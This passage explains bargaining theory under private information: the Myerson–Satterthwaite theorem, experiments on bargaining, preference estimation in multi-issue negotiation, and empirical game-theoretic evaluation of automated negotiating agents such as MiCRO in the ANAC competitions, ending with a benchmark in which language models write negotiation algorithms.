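The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* is at least *s* + 1/4, so the bicycle has to be worth at least 25 euros more to Bob than to Ann. If Ann values it at 30 euros and Bob at 60, she asks for 45, he bids 48.33, and the price is 46.67. If Ann values it at 40 instead, she asks for 51.67, Bob still bids 48.33, and they miss a deal that would have been worth 20 euros to the pair.

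Let *d* = *v* − *s* be the gain from a sale. Its probability density is 1 − *d* for *d* between 0 and 1. If Ann and Bob traded whenever *d* was positive, they would gain ∫*d*(1 − *d*)d*d* = 1/6 on average, or 16.67 euros. In equilibrium they trade only when *d* is at least 1/4, so the integral starts there and comes to 9/64, or 14.06 euros. They miss 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gain, because the sales they miss are the least valuable.

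Like the demand game, this game has other equilibria. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, prove that there are many for a whole class of beliefs, and that they are inefficient for nearly all beliefs. In one of them, Ann and Bob both treat 50 euros as the only possible price. Ann asks for 50 if the bicycle is worth less than that to her and for 100 otherwise, and Bob bids 50 if it is worth more than that to him and 0 otherwise. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and their combined gain averages only 12.50 euros.

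*Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* reports two experiments from 1998 in which each participant bargained for 50 rounds. The asking prices and bids of individual sellers and buyers agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium. This result is more favourable to the theory than those of the ultimatum experiments, possibly because a player who can't see the other's value can't easily tell an insulting price from a reasonable one.

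### Why no protocol finds every deal

No change of protocol can recover any of the missing 16% when values are spread evenly like these. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no equilibrium of any bargaining game gives a higher average gain than the straight-line strategies, as long as either party may decline to take part.

Their more general theorem concerns a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows only their own value for the object. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. The intervals overlap, both people are indifferent to risk, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more and each person, whatever their value, expects at least to break even.

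The *revelation principle* makes it manageable to prove results about all protocols, including those that nobody has invented. For any equilibrium of any game, a referee could ask both parties for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. In the sealed-bid game, if Ann reports 30, the referee writes down 45 for her. If Ann could gain by lying to the referee, she could also gain in the original game by acting as though her value were different, so her strategy would not be an equilibrium one. It is therefore enough to study games in which the parties report their values and have no reason to lie.

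With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rest of the proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose the bicycle changes hands whenever Bob values it more. Then Ann, with value *s*, sells it with probability 1 − *s*.
2. Ann can pretend that her value is slightly higher, say *s* + *e*. She then sells with the same probability and gets the same payments as somebody whose value really is *s* + *e*, but she gives up a bicycle that is worth *e* less to her. To keep her honest, the rules must let her expect about *e*(1 − *s*) more than that person.
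3. Adding up these advantages from *s* to 1 shows that Ann must expect at least (1 − *s*)²/2. Averaged over all her possible values, this is 1/6.
4. By the same argument Bob must expect at least *v*²/2, which also averages 1/6.
5. The two of them must therefore expect 1/3 in total, but the sales only create 1/6.

The rules have to promise the two sides 33.33 euros on average, but selling the bicycle yields an average gain of only 16.67. The smallest subsidy that would cover the difference is also 16.67 euros. If no one pays it, some worthwhile sales cannot take place, and they have to be the ones that add little to the gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example the average difference in value among completed sales must be at least 50 euros under any protocol, compared with 33.33 under efficient trade. In both equilibria of the sealed-bid game above, this average is exactly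 50 euros.

Most of the theorem's conditions can fail in practice. It doesn't apply when a sale is certain to be worthwhile. If the bicycle is certainly worth less than 40 euros to Ann and more than 60 to Bob, a fixed price of 50 always works. The theorem also requires that the values can fall anywhere in their intervals. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is then efficient, because the only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and both accept it. Finally, the theorem doesn't hold if the parties have to take part whatever their values turn out to be. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed an efficient mechanism without a subsidy, but some people who enter it can expect to lose.

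Ownership also matters. Lecture notes on the theorem from Ohio State University describe a case where each person owns half of the object. Both report their values, and the one with the higher report buys the other's half for a third of that report. If Ann reports 30 euros and Bob 60, he pays her 20 and keeps the bicycle. Neither knows in advance whether they will be the buyer or the seller, and a false report that helps a seller hurts a buyer. Neither therefore gains by lying, and the bicycle always goes to the person who values it more.

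Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the theorem requires each person's utility to rise by the same amount with every extra euro. If the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough, efficient trade is possible despite private information. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the model to two people who negotiate over two assets, where each person's private information has three dimensions instead of one. An earlier draft of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many papers in which trade approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Those results are relevant to large marketplaces, but not to a negotiation between only Ann and Bob.

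### What an offer gives away

Knowledge matters more in a non-cooperative model than in a cooperative one. In a cooperative model with known preferences, the theorist writes the utility functions into a formula, and nothing the parties do can alter them. In a non-cooperative model with private preferences, information can pass between the parties only through their moves, and each party chooses its moves for its own benefit. Bob therefore has a reason to keep what he knows from Ann.

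In the earlier example, Ann's value is 40 euros and Bob's is 60, so Ann asks for 51.67 and Bob bids 48.33. If they opened the envelopes together, each could work out the other's value exactly, because both strategies rise steadily with value. Both would see that a price of 50 would leave each of them 10 euros better off, but the rules have ended the talks. If the rules let them continue, they would probably settle near 50. But then Bob would bid less than 48.33 in the first place, because that bid would reveal his value of 60 and he would want to appear to value the item less.

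In *Bargaining with incomplete information*, a buyer and a seller negotiate over time, and delay leaves both worse off. Before making an offer, the seller has to consider how much it will reveal to the buyer. The model explains inefficient bargaining without assuming that anybody is irrational. *Bargaining with Two-sided Incomplete Information*, by Chatterjee and Samuelson (1987; Larry Samuelson, not William), studies alternating offers without a deadline when both sides have private information and their moves may reveal it. It shows that an equilibrium exists and is almost always unique. In Rubinstein's model, the players have no private information and agree on the first offer.

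### Experiments with what bargainers know

Alvin Roth and several colleagues ran experiments that varied what people knew about each other while holding everything else fixed. In the design Roth and Michael Malouf introduced in 1979, two people divide 100 lottery tickets, and each person's share of the tickets is their chance of winning their own prize. If they can't agree, neither gets any tickets.

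The lottery removes the need to measure anybody's attitude to risk. A person in this experiment either wins a prize or doesn't, so we can set the utility of winning at 1 and of not winning at 0, whatever the size of the prize. A person's utility is then their share of the tickets. Both people can see how many tickets there are, so they know everything about the bargaining problem that Nash's theory uses, even if neither knows what the other's prize is worth. Nash's solution is 50 tickets each, and information about the prizes should make no difference.

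When people bargaining over lottery tickets knew only their own prize, they mostly split the tickets evenly. When they knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, so the person with the smaller prize got more tickets.

Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982) then asked whose knowledge caused the change. One player's prize was 20 dollars and the other's was 5, so 20 tickets for the first and 80 for the second would give each an expected 4 dollars. They varied whether neither, one or both players knew both prizes, and whether each knew what the other knew. The 5-dollar player's knowledge mattered most. When that player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around the even split and the 20–80 split, and the 20-dollar player's average share fell from about half of the tickets to about a third. Pairs failed to agree most often when the 5-dollar player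 knew both prizes but the 20-dollar player could not be sure of that.

Information about the prizes seems to matter because it gives the 5-dollar player an argument for a different split, and arguments can affect which of the game's many equilibria the players reach. People may also simply care about equal winnings, in which case the tickets never captured their utility, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 20-dollar player sometimes knew both prizes and still took half of the tickets. In a third experiment, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan stated the prizes in chips that each person could exchange for money at a private rate. Information about the chips had much less effect than information about dollars. Both are irrelevant in the theory, but participants saw a fair division only in the dollar amounts.

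These experiments used small prizes, and the theorist chose what the bargainers knew. Brad Larsen's 2021 study of wholesale used-car auctions in the United States shows how much private information might cost in a real market. Sellers set a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is lower, the auction house takes it to the seller, who can accept it, refuse it or name another price. The seller and the highest bidder then take turns until one accepts or gives up, so the protocol resembles alternating offers.

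Larsen had records of more than a quarter of a million attempted sales. He used the secret minimums, the auction bids and each side's decisions to accept or walk away to estimate limits on what the cars were worth to both sides. In more than half of the failed negotiations, both sides could have gained from a sale, and the failures lost between 12% and 23% of the possible gains. The 16% in the bicycle example lies in that range by coincidence, so it doesn't test the model. An earlier version of the study found that the dealers achieved 80 to 91% of the best result any protocol could reach given their private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore explains only part of the loss, and the rest comes from the protocol or from the way the dealers use it.

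### Estimating preferences from offers

A program that doesn't have its opponent's utility function can try to estimate it from the opponent's offers. This is most useful when the parties negotiate several issues at once, since they may care about different ones.

Suppose Ann is letting a flat to Bob. The rent can be 900, 1,000 or 1,100 euros, and the lease can start in June, July or August. Bob wants a low rent and an early start. On each issue, his best option scores 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst one 0. Ann doesn't know how much weight he gives to each issue, and considers two hypotheses equally likely:

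- **Rent:** Bob gives the rent a weight of 0.8 and the date 0.2.
- **Date:** Bob gives the rent a weight of 0.2 and the date 0.8.

Ann also needs an assumption about how Bob negotiates. Say she expects him to open with his favourite contract and then give up about 0.1 of utility each turn. She treats departures from this path as random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov proposed a method of this kind in 2008 that uses many more hypotheses.

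| Bob's offer | Utility Ann expects | Utility under "rent" | Utility under "date" | Probability of "date" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, June | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000, June | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 75% |
| 1,100, June | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 99.6% |

The last column comes from *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the new offer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The "date" hypothesis predicted the second offer exactly. The "rent" hypothesis was off by 0.3, and under the bell curve an error of that size is about a third as likely as no error. The odds therefore move from even to about 3 to 1 in favour of "date".

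If Ann cares mainly about the rent and slightly prefers an August start, her weights are the reverse of Bob's. The obvious compromise of 1,000 euros and July is worth 0.5 to each of them, but a rent of 1,100 euros with a June start is worth 0.8 to each. If she knew nothing about his weights, she could find this better contract only by luck.

Other programs count how often each option appears in the other side's offers. They assume that people ask more often for what they like, and that they change their position least on what matters most. Suppose that in ten offers Bob has asked for June nine times and July once, and for a rent of 900 four times, 1,000 three times and 1,100 three times. His most common date appears nine times and his most common rent four times, so the estimated weights are 9/13 for the date and 4/13 for the rent, or about 0.69 and 0.31. The true weights are 0.8 and 0.2,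 so the estimate is rough, but it correctly ranks the date above the rent, and Ann doesn't have to guess how fast Bob concedes.

Both methods make assumptions about Bob's strategy and fail when those assumptions are wrong. If Bob repeats "900, June" ten times, Ann learns nothing about his weights from either method, because the counts are ten for both issues and both hypotheses about his weights predict the offers equally well. She also cannot easily tell whether Bob refuses her offers because he has a cousin or because he is stubborn, since he would refuse the same offers in either case.

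Bob may also mislead Ann on purpose, though it is harder to lie with an offer than with words. If he cares about the rent but offers 1,100 with a June start to hide this, Ann may accept, leaving him with a contract worth only 0.2 to him. Merely saying that he needs to move in by June carries no such risk, so that claim deserves less trust.

### Negotiating without an estimate

Ann can sometimes do well without estimating Bob's preferences. If Bob makes her a final offer, she needs to know only whether it is worth more to her than no agreement. If he divides the money into two piles and lets her choose, she needs to know only which pile she prefers. Such estimates can be unnecessary in larger negotiations too. For example, an agent using De Jonge's *MiCRO* strategy makes offers in order of its own utility and decides when to concede by counting the opponent's different offers.

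Hazon and colleagues also study the protocol used in the game of six restaurants, where nobody may repeat a refused offer, for parties who know only their own rankings and have not even probabilities for the other's. Such a party would want a strategy that is a best reply whatever the other's ranking turns out to be. The researchers prove that no pair of strategies has this property in every subgame. In their counterexample, a party who acts on her true ranking gets her third choice, but she could get her second by behaving as if she ranked the other party's two favourites last.

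A player can instead use the cautious strategy, which guarantees the best worst-case result and requires only counting. If Ann goes first, she has two refusals, so she treats her two worst restaurants as unacceptable and offers or accepts any of the others. After each refusal she counts again. Bob, who has three refusals, does the same with his three worst.

Suppose Ann and Bob have the rankings from the earlier example, and each always offers the best restaurant they have left. Ann offers F, and Bob refuses. Bob offers A, and Ann refuses. She offers E, he refuses, and then he offers C, which she accepts. They would have reached the same result with full information. Hazon and colleagues show that this always happens when no restaurant is in the unacceptable part of both rankings, because then only one restaurant is acceptable to both.

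If the two parts overlap, the parties' ignorance can change the result. Suppose Bob prefers F to B, so his ranking is A, C, F, B, D, E. He can now accept either C or F on the first turn. With full information the result is F, Ann's favourite. The cautious strategy allows her to offer either F or C first, and she gets whichever she offers. The researchers suggest that she start with her favourite, because a cautious opponent finds at least as many outcomes acceptable as unacceptable.

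A party following the cautious strategy pessimistically assumes that its opponent might do anything, even though the opponent also wants a good restaurant. Hazon and colleagues show that the strategy also makes sense under a milder assumption. If each party expects the other to play well but assumes the worst about the other's ranking, every pair of cautious strategies is an equilibrium. The guarantee still depends on both parties knowing the number of restaurants and knowing that each would rather eat at any of them than fail to agree. If Bob would rather stay home than go to E, Ann can no longer be sure that he will accept the last restaurant on the list.

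## Comparing negotiation strategies by experiment

Ann and Bob can solve the restaurant game by counting refusals, but nobody can solve a match in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which researchers have run since 2010 to compare negotiating programs. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes and analyses the main league of the 2022 competition. In each match, two programs had 60 seconds to agree on a contract from a set of several hundred to about 10,000. Each program had access to its own utility function but not the other's, and both scored 0 if they ran out of time.

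A Bayesian equilibrium of this game would require the two designers to agree on the probabilities of each other's preferences, and they don't. The number of turns is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast the programs compute and how long their messages take to arrive. *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments* (Williams, 2012) points out that under such a deadline, the time a program spends thinking counts against it, but the number of offers it makes does not. The game would be too large to solve theoretically anyway, since with 1,000 possible contracts there are 10^30 ways to make the first ten proposals.

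Researchers therefore take a few complete programs and run them against each other. This is still non-cooperative game theory. If Ann and Bob each choose a program to negotiate for them, they choose separately and no contract binds them to their choice, so choosing a program is a move. This gives a much smaller game in which each party moves once, as with the sealed envelopes. The programs still exchange offers and replies, but the theorist sees only the average result.

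Let *U*(*s*, *t*) be the average utility that program *s* gets against program *t* across many scenarios, both sides of each scenario, and any random delays. Averaging requires a common scale, so ANAC's utility functions run from 0 to 1, and a scenario about a party counts as much as one about a company takeover.

### Why the tournament winner may be a poor choice

The usual way to rank programs is a tournament in which all the programs play each other and the highest average score wins. Suppose three programs negotiate over Ann and Bob's 100 euros. *Hard* asks for 90 and barely lowers its demand, *Soft* concedes quickly, and *Mirror* concedes only when the other side does. Each row of this invented table shows a program's average earnings in euros.

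| | Against Hard | Against Soft | Against Mirror | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | 10 | 90 | 30 | 43.3 |
| **Soft** | 10 | 50 | 45 | 35.0 |
| **Mirror** | 25 | 52 | 50 | 42.3 |

Hard wins only because it can exploit Soft. If Soft's designer withdraws, Hard's average falls to 20 and Mirror's to 37.5. If a second designer enters a copy of Soft, Hard's average rises to 55 and its lead over Mirror grows from 1 euro to about 10.

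A tournament average is the right measure for someone who expects to meet each entrant equally often, but the list of entrants depends largely on who happens to sign up. In 2022, 12 of the 19 agents came from two institutions, Bar-Ilan University and the College of Management Academic Studies, which sent six each. If the designers at either place had similar ideas, the average counted those ideas several times. Renting concludes that ranking by average score is not robust enough, and sees no clear alternative.

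The averages can also be too close to separate the best programs. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020), Renting, Hoos and Jonker ran a tournament among past competitors in which the winner's margin was about 0.01%. They then added their own agent, whose settings an algorithm had tuned on 20 opponents and 56 scenarios. It beat the next-best agent by 5.1% against opponents and in scenarios not used in tuning. They regard the search for one best strategy as misguided, and prefer to tune a flexible agent for the opponents and scenarios it is likely to face.

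### From scores to a game

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* uses the same experiments but treats the results as the payoff table of a game. For two parties it goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of programs.
2. Run every pair many times, including each program against a copy of itself, on many scenarios and from both sides.
3. Write the average utility of each program against each opponent in a table.
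4. For each opponent, find the program that scores highest against it. This is the best reply.
5. Look for a pair of programs that are best replies to each other. Such a pair is an *empirical Nash equilibrium*.

In the table above, Mirror is the best reply to Hard, earning 25 where Hard would earn 10. It is also the best reply to itself, earning 50 where the other two strategies would earn 45 and 30. So Ann and Bob are in equilibrium if both use Mirror. They are not in equilibrium if both use Hard, the tournament winner, because either could raise their earnings from 10 to 25 by switching to Mirror. Hard is the best reply only to Soft, and nobody has a reason to use Soft, since Mirror earns more than Soft against all three strategies.

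Researchers have applied this analysis to ANAC almost from the start. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* used it to test the robustness of strategies from the 2011 competition, which had eighteen teams, and found that the most adaptive ones performed well against different opponents. Williams applied the analysis to his own program and found that, in scenarios where delay reduced payoffs, no party could gain by replacing that program with another of the four best.

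That result covers only four programs, and a fifth might do better. An empirical equilibrium applies only to the programs in its table, so it is a much weaker result than a Nash equilibrium of the full negotiation game, in which no player could gain by unilaterally switching to any other strategy.

The equilibrium may also involve randomising. In the concession game, the only equilibrium in which Ann and Bob follow the same plan is for each to insist one time in five. Insisting and conceding then earn the same on average, so Ann has no reason to prefer either. This result could describe a market in which a fifth of the programs insist, but it doesn't help rank two programs.

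The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of programs in each negotiation. Nineteen programs form 190 pairs and 1,330 groups of three, counting those in which a program meets a copy of itself. For his analysis of the 2022 competition, Renting ran 427,500 sessions. He ran them in parallel, because running them one after another would have taken 297 days if each had used its full minute.

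The most doubtful assumption is that the people choosing the programs know the table. Ann can work out the best reply to Mirror only if she has a copy to experiment with. Designers enter ANAC without knowing which rivals they will face, so they could not have used the equilibrium as advice. The equilibrium is more useful to people who choose a program afterwards, when the code and results are public. It then predicts which choices would last.

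### A strategy that only counts

Whether strategies were judged by the average or the equilibrium affected the assessment of *MiCRO* (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers). *MiCRO Agent 2022* (De Jonge, 2022) defines it as a program that, before the talks, lists all possible offers from best to worst for its own side (ω₁, ω₂ and so on). During the talks, it counts the different offers it has made (*m*) and received (*n*).

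- If *m* ≤ *n*, it proposes the next offer on its list, ω₍*m*+1₎.
- If *m* > *n*, it repeats one of its earlier offers, picked at random.
- It accepts an offer that is at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to make. That is ω₍*m*+1₎ if *m* ≤ *n*, and ω₍*m*₎ otherwise.

A version of MiCRO with a reservation value never proposes or accepts anything below that value. MiCRO doesn't estimate the other side's preferences, learn from earlier negotiations, or need tuning. It needs only a ranking of possible agreements rather than utilities.

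Suppose Ann and Bob both use MiCRO to choose among the six restaurants, and may now repeat offers. Ann ranks the restaurants F, E, D, C, B, A, and Bob ranks them A, C, B, F, D, E.

| Turn | Party | Own different offers (*m*) | Other's different offers (*n*) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 0 | 0 | proposes F |
| 2 | Bob | 0 | 1 | proposes A |
| 3 | Ann | 1 | 1 | proposes E |
| 4 | Bob | 1 | 2 | proposes C |
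| 5 | Ann | 2 | 2 | proposes D |
| 6 | Bob | 2 | 3 | proposes B |
| 7 | Ann | 3 | 3 | proposes C |
| 8 | Bob | 3 | 4 | accepts C |

Ann and Bob both work down their lists, like the parties in de Jonge's many-equilibria theorem, but they have no target, and each goes as far as the other does. If Bob keeps repeating A instead, Ann proposes F, then E, and then only repeats those two. Bob can't get her to concede further without making new offers himself, which is why MiCRO is hard to exploit.

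MiCRO also can't exploit its opponents. If Bob's program is about to give in completely, an opponent that holds out at F will get F, while MiCRO may already have conceded several places. De Jonge wrote in May 2022 that MiCRO had beaten the top agents of four earlier competitions, but that it might not score very high in a tournament with weaker agents, because others would take more points from them.

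MiCRO came 9th out of 19 in the 2022 competition. The organisers had invited designers to write agents that learned from one match to the next, and each agent met every other one 50 times in a row under its real name. Eleven agents learned, and Renting found that they clearly outperformed the rest. He also found that an agent that did not learn formed an empirical Nash equilibrium. That agent was MiCRO, and in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) call its equilibrium the best among the submitted agents. In 2023 MiCRO came second out of 15.

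Learning can raise a program's average score even though MiCRO is in equilibrium, because the two measures depend on different matches. A program that remembers which opponents give way gains points against weak ones, and those matches count in the average. In the equilibrium the only opponent is MiCRO, which cannot be pushed into conceding more, so remembering it doesn't help. Which result matters to Ann depends on which programs hers will meet. She would do better to enter a learner in a competition full of student projects, but in a market where owners keep replacing weak programs, the case for MiCRO gets stronger over time.

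De Jonge has also proved that, under certain conditions, MiCRO is optimal among the strategies he calls consistent. The conditions matter because MiCRO has to sort every possible offer. The 2014 competition had scenarios with about 10^30 possible deals, too many for any computer to list. Even with 10,000 offers, two copies of MiCRO that each have to go 3,000 places down their lists need about 6,000 turns, or 100 a second under the 2022 deadline of 60 seconds. Against a program that makes one offer a second, MiCRO would concede about 60 places before time ran out.

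### Three negotiators

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations among three or more parties, where everyone must consent to an agreement. The new version compares its own count with the smallest count among the others. If it used the largest, two MiCROs facing a stubborn third party would keep conceding in response to each other, and might reach a deal that is excellent for the third party and poor for the two MiCROs.

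Using the smallest count can stall the negotiation until the deadline. Suppose Bob is one offer behind Ann and Carol. Ann repeats an old offer while she waits for him, and Bob accepts it instead of proposing something new. Carol rejects it and repeats an old offer too. Nobody's count has changed, so the same thing can happen again. Counting an acceptance as an offer solves this, since both are concessions.

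This version competed against Atlas3, PonPoko and AgreeableAgent2018, the winners of ANAC 2015, 2017 and 2018. With repeats allowed, the four programs form 20 groups of three. Each group negotiated in ten scenarios, with all six ways of assigning the three utility functions, so a full round takes 1,200 sessions. The utilities here are multiplied by 100.

| Program | Average utility | Average when it reached agreement | Agreement rate |
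|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 87.53 | 92.62% |
| AgreeableAgent | 80.46 | 81.70 | 98.33% |
| PonPoko | 79.59 | 88.07 | 89.64% |
| Atlas3 | 75.84 | 76.51 | 99.00% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent is about twice the standard error of the difference, and the researchers themselves say it may not be statistically significant.

The ranking again depends on the entrants. AgreeableAgent finished ahead of PonPoko, but PonPoko would have won the tournament if we leave out every group that contains a MiCRO. The published figures then give PonPoko 83.3 and AgreeableAgent 82.6. PonPoko falls behind when MiCRO takes part because it does very badly in groups with two MiCROs.

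Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues looked for equilibria by fixing the programs of two parties and comparing the third party's four options. These are six of the ten cases, with the best reply in bold.

| Other two parties | MiCRO | PonPoko | AgreeableAgent | Atlas3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO, MiCRO | **0.8369** | 0.6146 | 0.7165 | 0.7591 |
| PonPoko, PonPoko | 0.7435 | **0.7460** | 0.7267 | 0.7091 |
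| MiCRO, PonPoko | 0.6313 | 0.6927 | **0.7005** | 0.6876 |
| MiCRO, AgreeableAgent | **0.8068** | 0.8059 | 0.7587 | 0.7011 |
| PonPoko, AgreeableAgent | **0.8387** | 0.8195 | 0.7611 | 0.7203 |
| AgreeableAgent, AgreeableAgent | 0.8605 | **0.9181** | 0.8152 | 0.7224 |

There are two equilibria in which no party randomises its choice of strategy. All three parties use MiCRO in one and PonPoko in the other. Each party earns more in the MiCRO equilibrium, 0.8369 against 0.7460.

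Their further suggestion that MiCRO may be strategically dominant doesn't fit their own figures. A dominant strategy is a best reply whatever the others do, but MiCRO is the best reply in only four of the ten cases. If the other two parties use MiCRO and PonPoko, it is the worst of the four strategies. If each of the others picks MiCRO with some probability and PonPoko otherwise, MiCRO is a better choice than PonPoko only when that probability is above about 36%. A party that expected the others to use PonPoko would therefore have no reason to switch to MiCRO.

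The evidence for the MiCRO equilibrium is stronger than the evidence for the PonPoko one. A party that leaves the MiCRO equilibrium loses at least 0.078, a large amount, while one that leaves the PonPoko equilibrium for MiCRO loses 0.0025, which is less than the standard error of either program's overall average. The only thing that stops a group with one MiCRO, one PonPoko and one AgreeableAgent from being a third equilibrium is that PonPoko's user could gain 0.0009 by switching to MiCRO. With somewhat different random events, the experiment could easily have found one equilibrium or three.

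Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues treat MiCRO's success mainly as a warning about the test scenarios. If a program that ignores its opponents' preferences can match programs that model them, the scenarios may be too easy to reward the modelling. De Jonge had already argued this for two parties in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022), where MiCRO was meant as a benchmark, not as a strategy for practical use. One could also conclude that opponent modelling is less useful than its designers hoped. Repeating the comparison in harder scenarios, especially ones with too many possible agreements for MiCRO to list, would test which explanation is right.

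### Cooperative solutions as yardsticks

These experiments also use ideas from cooperative theory. Researchers often report how far agreements are from the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, how far they are from being Pareto-optimal, and the sum of the parties' utilities. The 2022 competition had one ranking for individual utility and another for the sum.

These measures assume full knowledge of the preferences. In their 2020 experiments, Renting and colleagues analyse performance using the Nash bargaining solution, which they calculate from both parties' true utility functions, although their agent has only an estimate of its opponent's. They can validly do this because the experimenters supplied both functions. The measure is usually unavailable in a real negotiation, where there may be nobody who knows both.

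A yardstick such as the Nash bargaining solution also measures the quality of the agreement rather than how well one party did. In the talks about the flat, Ann gives the rent a weight of 0.8 and prefers a late start, while Bob gives the start date a weight of 0.8 and prefers an early one. The Nash bargaining solution is a rent of 1,100 euros from June, which is worth 0.8 to each of them.

| Agreement | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Distance from the Nash solution |
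|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 euros, June | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1,100 euros, July | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 euros, July | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

By this measure the second and third agreements are almost equally bad, but Ann would much rather have the second, which gives her more than the Nash solution does. If her program regularly reaches such agreements, a designer who minimises the distance would make it get less for her. The distance is a good measure for a mediator, or for a platform that wants both sides to come back. Ann should judge her program by her own average utility, and use the distance to check whether it is missing deals that would be better for both sides.

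### When language models write the strategies

People write the programs in these competitions, but language models can write them too. In NegotiateBench, a public benchmark, several models each write a haggling algorithm, and the algorithms compete on randomly generated negotiations. After each session, every model receives its current algorithm and a sample of the results and tries to improve the algorithm. This cycle repeats indefinitely. The aim is to compare the models on a task whose right answer nobody could have known when the models were trained.

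The models again choose strategies separately, and each one's score depends on what the others choose. But the payoff table changes after every session, because each revision replaces a row and a column. A model that tops the leaderboard has written good replies to its current rivals, and, like Hard, it may owe its place to one rival that gives way too easily. The organisers could test whether an algorithm would last by freezing the current versions, running every pairing, including each algorithm against itself, and looking for the equilibria. If no model can find a further improvement, the algorithms are at something like an empirical equilibrium, but only with respect to the changes the models thought of.
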